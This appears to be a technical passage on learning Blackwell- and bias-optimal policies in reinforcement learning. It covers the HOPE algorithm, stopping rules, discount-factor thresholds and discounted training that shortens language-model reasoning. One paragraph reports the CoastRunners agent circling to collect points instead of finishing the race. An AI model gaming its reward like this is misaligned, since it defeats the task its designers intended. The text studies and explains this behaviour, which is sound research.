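The algorithms described so far take the rewards and transition probabilities as given. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to estimate them by trying actions and recording what happens, so its model is always slightly wrong. With a fixed discount factor, this does limited harm, because a policy that is optimal for a nearly correct model is nearly optimal for the true one. Bias optimality is more fragile because it compares only policies with exactly equal gain, and almost any estimation error makes their estimated gains differ.

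Sridhar Mahadevan brought Veinott's criteria into reinforcement learning with a 1996 paper on sensitive discount optimality. Dewanto and Gallagher call the paper seminal and argue that methods for learning average-reward policies already contain what is needed to learn policies that meet the stricter criteria in Veinott's hierarchy. Few people tried to do this, and Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic MDPs*, remark that the field had paid Blackwell optimality very little attention. As far as they knew, nobody had asked how many observations it takes to identify a Blackwell-optimal policy with a given confidence.

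### One unknown number

Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, show the difficulty in a model with two states and a single unknown number, θ. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state, for these average rewards:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 0 |
| State 2 | 2 + θ | 3 |

The agent knows everything except θ. Each time it stays in state 2, it sees 2 + θ plus noise with standard deviation 1.

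The only gain-optimal policy is to settle in state 2 if θ is positive and in state 1 if θ is negative. At θ = 0 both policies have a gain of 2, but settling in state 1 has the higher bias, because moving there from state 2 gives a reward of 3, 1 above the gain, while moving the other way gives a reward of 0, 2 below it. So exactly one policy is bias-optimal for each θ, but that policy changes as soon as θ rises above zero.

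If θ is 0, an agent that averages its observations and solves the estimated model gets a positive estimate half the time. It therefore picks the wrong policy half the time, however many observations it has. No statistical test can establish that θ = 0 either, since a million observations can rule out θ = 0.01 but not θ = 0.0001.

A discount factor close to one doesn't remove the problem. For a small positive θ, settling in state 2 is optimal from both states only when β is at least 2/(2 + θ), which is about 0.995 for θ = 0.01 and 0.99995 for θ = 0.0001. At θ = 0, settling in state 1 is optimal at every β, so the Blackwell threshold drops from almost one to zero. Boone and Tuynman point out that when the model is uncertain, such jumps make it harder to use Grand-Clément and Petrik's reduction, which solves one discounted problem with β above the threshold.

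### Deterministic models

Boone and Gaujal studied models in which each action leads to a known next state and only the average rewards are unknown. The learner can try any action in any state any number of times, without having to reach that state first. It must eventually stop and output a Blackwell-optimal policy, with an error probability of at most a chosen δ.

They found that this is possible only if the model has one loop with a higher average reward than every other loop, and only one bias-optimal policy. If a model violates either condition, no algorithm can keep its error probability low on all the models close to that model. Their paper gives the two-state model with θ = 0 as an example. It has a unique bias-optimal policy, but staying in state 1 and staying in state 2 are two loops with the same average reward.

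When the bias-optimal policy is unique, it is also the only Blackwell-optimal one, so the higher orders of Veinott's hierarchy are not needed. When several policies are bias-optimal and only the higher orders separate them, a learner can't be sure which is Blackwell optimal. For example, the earlier reward streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, … differ only at order 2. If the 2 is really 2.0001, the second stream has the higher bias and is Blackwell optimal, and no finite amount of noisy data can rule that out.

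Both conditions hold with probability one if the average rewards are random draws from a continuous distribution. But many models use rewards of 0 and 1, which often produce exact ties, and a near tie can delay the learner almost as long as an exact one. Boone and Gaujal note that the number of observations any algorithm needs can be arbitrarily large. Their method keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and stops when every model within those ranges has the same optimal policy. In the worst case, the number of observations it needs exceeds their lower bound by a factor of about the square of the number of states.

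### Keeping near ties

An agent that never has to stop can do better. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized) handles random transitions as well as random rewards, and its recommendation is allowed to be wrong for a while. At each time t, HOPE does the following:

1. Build a model from the average rewards and transition frequencies seen so far.
2. Run policy iteration through the orders of Veinott's hierarchy, but treat actions as tied if they differ by at most t^(−1/4).
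3. Recommend one of the policies that survive.
4. Take a random action and record the result.

The tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation error, which is roughly proportional to t^(−1/2). In the two-state model, random exploration tries each of the four actions about a quarter of the time, which gives these figures:

| Time t | Typical error in the estimate of θ | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
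| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

If θ = 0, the estimate soon lies well inside the tolerance, so HOPE keeps both policies as gain-optimal candidates and selects state 1 by its bias. If θ = 0.05, HOPE treats the policies as tied and recommends the wrong one until the tolerance falls below 0.05 at t = 160,000. By then the typical error is only 0.005, so an agent that acted directly on its estimate would have found the right policy much earlier. HOPE is designed to be slower near a tie so that it is right when the tie is exact.

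The general proof follows the same reasoning. A small enough error in the model causes a proportionally small error in the bias and in each later coefficient. Eventually the tolerance is larger than these errors but smaller than any real difference that policy iteration has to detect, so HOPE keeps every true tie and no false ones. From then on, policy iteration on the estimated model gives the same result as exact policy iteration on the true model. The probability that HOPE recommends a policy that is not n-discount optimal therefore tends to zero for every order n from −1 upwards. In a model with N states, running HOPE at order N − 1 is enough for Blackwell optimality.

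Boone and Tuynman assume that the model is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy can get from one to the other. Random exploration then tries every action in every state repeatedly. Without this assumption, an early action could trap the agent in a region where it never sees the best rewards.

### When a learner can stop

HOPE's recommendation is eventually very likely to be right, but the agent may be unable to tell when. A stopping rule with a guarantee must ensure, on every communicating model, that if the algorithm stops, the policy it returns is wrong with probability at most δ. The question is on which models such an algorithm is certain to stop.

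The answer depends on Bellman optimality, which a policy has if its own gain and bias satisfy the gain and bias equations, the first two of the nested equations. No action then gives a one-step improvement at order −1, and no action that ties at order −1 gives one at order 0. Every bias-optimal policy is Bellman optimal, and every Bellman-optimal policy is gain optimal, but neither converse holds. The owner of the machine has two Bellman-optimal policies, waiting and paying the mechanic, and only waiting is bias optimal.

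Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm with a guarantee can be certain to stop on a given model exactly when that model has only one Bellman-optimal policy. The condition is the same whether the goal is a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

Surprisingly, gain optimality is no easier. Waiting and paying both have the maximal gain of 5, so an algorithm could name either and be right. But if the chance of a broken machine recovering overnight were 0.499 instead of 0.5, the gain from waiting would fall to 4.998, and only paying would be gain optimal. If the chance were 0.501, only waiting would be. However long the owner's records are, they fit both possibilities, so the owner can't safely name either policy.

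Not every tie in gain has this effect. If the two-state model with θ = −0.5 has another action that moves the agent from state 2 to state 1, with a reward of 1 instead of 3, an agent that settles in state 1 has a gain of 2 whichever action it uses to get there. But the action with reward 3 is better by 2 in a one-step comparison, and no small error can reverse that. The policy that uses it is the only Bellman-optimal one, and an algorithm can safely return it.

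### Why uniqueness is necessary and sufficient

The proof that uniqueness is necessary starts from the fact that a finite record of observations can't distinguish models that are similar enough. An algorithm that stops on one model will probably return the same policy on all very similar models. Its guarantee therefore holds only if that policy is optimal for all of them.

Boone and Tuynman then show that no such policy exists when a model has two Bellman-optimal policies. They take any Bellman-optimal policy that is unichain, meaning here that it has a single set of states it keeps returning to, and make two tiny changes to the model so that this policy becomes the only gain-optimal one. They call this "shattering".

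The first change subtracts a small amount from the reward of every action that the policy doesn't use. The policy keeps its gain and bias, and every alternative action is now strictly worse in a one-step comparison. Another policy may still have the same gain, however, if it uses the worse actions only in states that it soon leaves and never returns to. The second change therefore adds a small chance of jumping to a random state at every step. Every policy now keeps returning to every state, so any policy that uses the worse actions has a lower gain. A further small adjustment to the rewards offsets the effect of the jumps on the one-step comparisons.

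If a communicating model has several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them are unichain. Each of these unichain policies is the only gain-optimal policy of some model arbitrarily close to the original, so no policy is optimal for all nearby models. When only one policy is gain-optimal, it is also the only candidate at every higher order of optimality, so the same argument holds for those orders.

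For the converse, suppose that there is only one Bellman-optimal policy. It is then unichain, and every other action is strictly worse in a one-step comparison. The gain of a unichain policy and the differences in its bias between states change only slightly when the model does, so the policy remains the only Bellman-optimal one within some distance of the model. Boone and Tuynman give a distance that is safe and easy to compute. It is the smaller of 1/α and

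Δ / ((1 + 4α)(2 + span of h)),

where Δ is the smallest amount by which an unused action is worse, h is the bias, and its span is its highest value minus its lowest. The number α is the expected time to reach a suitably chosen state that the policy keeps returning to, from the worst starting state.

HOPE can stop once its estimation error is below this distance. With N states, K state-action pairs and m observations of the least-tried pair, the rule bounds the error by √(N log(2K(1 + t)/δ)/m).

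The stopping rule is conservative. For the two-state model with θ = −0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give a stopping time of around a million steps when the rewards are divided by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. A few hundred tries are enough to distinguish the two rewards for staying. Boone and Tuynman leave open how many observations are necessary. They suggest that learners aim for nearly optimal policies instead, so that they don't have to recognise exact ties.

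### Distracting rewards

In practice, most reinforcement learning sets a discount factor and solves the discounted problem. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), marked as work in progress, examines how hard it is to choose that factor when the agent doesn't know the model.

The central example is a "distracting" MDP. An agent can stay where it is for a small reward c at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Walking is better when βᴴ exceeds c. With c = 0.01, an agent with β = 0.9 walks only if the good state is at most 43 steps away, and an agent with β = 0.99 walks up to 458 steps. Beyond that distance the agent stays where it is forever, which is not even gain optimal.

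An agent that knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a safe discount factor. Denis proves that knowing any two of the three is not enough, because the third can move the threshold arbitrarily close to one. For example, if the distance is 100 and the good state gives a reward of 1, the threshold is about 0.955 when the nearby reward is 0.01 and about 0.9999 when it is 0.99. General threshold bounds avoid this problem by limiting both the size and the precision of the rewards.

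Denis also warns that an approximate solver may return the wrong policy even when the discount factor β is above the threshold. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal discounted value with high probability. With β less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold of 0.8472, all five runs ended at the small reward after about 26 billion steps each. With β = 0.85, all five found the good state after about 100 billion steps.

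The failures were close to inevitable because the experiment set β almost exactly where the two policies tie. The successes are harder to explain, because at β = 0.85 the measured difference in value between the policies was still only 0.0025. That is far below the permitted error of 0.1, so the algorithm could have returned the wrong policy there too without violating its guarantee. The experiments support leaving a margin above the threshold, but they don't show how large it should be.

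Denis offers the same explanation for an OpenAI experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the trained agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had blamed a badly chosen reward. Denis did not test the discounting explanation, and a higher discount factor would help only if finishing the race earned more in the long run than circling.

### Shorter reasoning in language models

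Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used a discount factor slightly below one to train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models produce text in small units called tokens, and they receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is the model's accuracy, regardless of the length of the reasoning.

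Discounting by β per token changes the objective slightly. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses, the expected reward is

p − (1 − β) p (L − 1) + a term of order (1 − β)².

Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for all β close enough to one, maximises the model's accuracy first and then, among equally accurate policies, minimises the length of its correct responses. Because every response ends, all policies have a gain of zero in Veinott's hierarchy. Accuracy is the bias, and length enters at order 1.

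If β is too low, the model gives shorter but less accurate responses. Suppose it can write 200 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or write 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time. The shorter response has the higher discounted reward when β is below about 0.9988.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's claim that accuracy and length need not conflict, because length matters only when comparing policies with exactly the same accuracy. If longer reasoning always made a model even slightly more accurate, the Blackwell-optimal policy would be the longest one available. The length of wrong answers doesn't affect the objective. The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists requires a finite set of policies, which Ayoub and colleagues obtain by having the trained model always choose its most probable next token.

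In their training method, a correct answer earns βᴷ, where K counts the reasoning tokens but not the tokens of the final answer. The method does not discount rewards for correct formatting. When the team discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. A penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of itself keeps the model from suddenly learning to stop early. Where necessary, the team adjusted the number of training responses so that both versions of each model learned from similar amounts of text.

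Ayoub and colleagues set β as low as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems. They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for three of them on mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Average tokens, undiscounted | Average tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
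| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter in these tests. Those from the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, became 14 to 22 per cent shorter. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. The AMC and AIME are short tests, so the gains there amount to a few questions. Accuracy fell so little partly because the rule for choosing β excluded any setting that lowered accuracy in training.

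These results show that the models' responses had been longer than necessary, but not that training reached a Blackwell-optimal policy or that β was above the threshold. In a further experiment with a smaller model, lowering β shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

HOPE requires that the agent can always get back to any state. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, October 2026) removed this requirement. Its examples of irreversible actions include a robot going down a slope too steep to climb again. The learner must be given the states that each action can lead to, but not any probabilities. It also needs data from every part of the model, for example from a simulator or several separate runs.

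Yu and Heidt start from John Bather's decomposition, which splits the states into regions where the agent can stay forever and move between any two states, plus transient states where it can't remain. Their base algorithm learns the best gain available inside each region, then treats the whole model as a stopping problem in which the agent either settles in its current region or leaves for another. The estimated gains converge to the optimal ones, and after some finite time every policy the algorithm produces is gain optimal, though the agent can't verify when that time has come.

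The base algorithm ignores rewards collected while moving between regions, because its stopping problem gives every move a reward of zero. If two regions both have a gain of zero, the agent should move from one to the other when the move gives a reward of 1 and stay when it gives a reward of −1. The base algorithm can't distinguish these cases.

Another algorithm searches for nearly bias-optimal policies. It subtracts the estimated optimal gain from every reward, then learns discounted values with β close to one. These values converge to the optimal bias as β approaches one, by Blackwell's expansion. A working machine under waiting has a value of 1.66 at β = 0.99, close to its bias of 1.67.

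The algorithm keeps every action that is nearly optimal in this discounted problem. It then solves a new average-reward problem in which the reward in each state is the negative of that state's estimated bias, as in the last of Denardo's three steps. This can make a small difference between actions easier to detect. When the machine is broken and β = 0.99, paying once is worse than waiting by 0.083, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 keeps both actions. In the new problem, waiting has an average reward 0.75 higher than paying once.

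The algorithm must also keep noisy estimates from moving an action in and out of the set forever. An action enters the set when it comes within a small distance of the best, and leaves only when it falls behind by a larger distance. This guarantees that the set eventually stops changing. Yu and Heidt prove that the final policies are gain optimal, and that their bias is as close to the optimum as desired, if β is close enough to one and the tolerances are small enough. When the error is below a certain threshold, the policies are exactly bias optimal.

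How small the tolerances must be depends on the unknown model. Yu and Heidt's method keeps its tolerances and discount factor fixed while it runs, so a user who sets them badly may get a policy that never becomes bias optimal. In this respect the method is weaker than HOPE, whose tolerance shrinks automatically and eventually becomes small enough for any communicating model.
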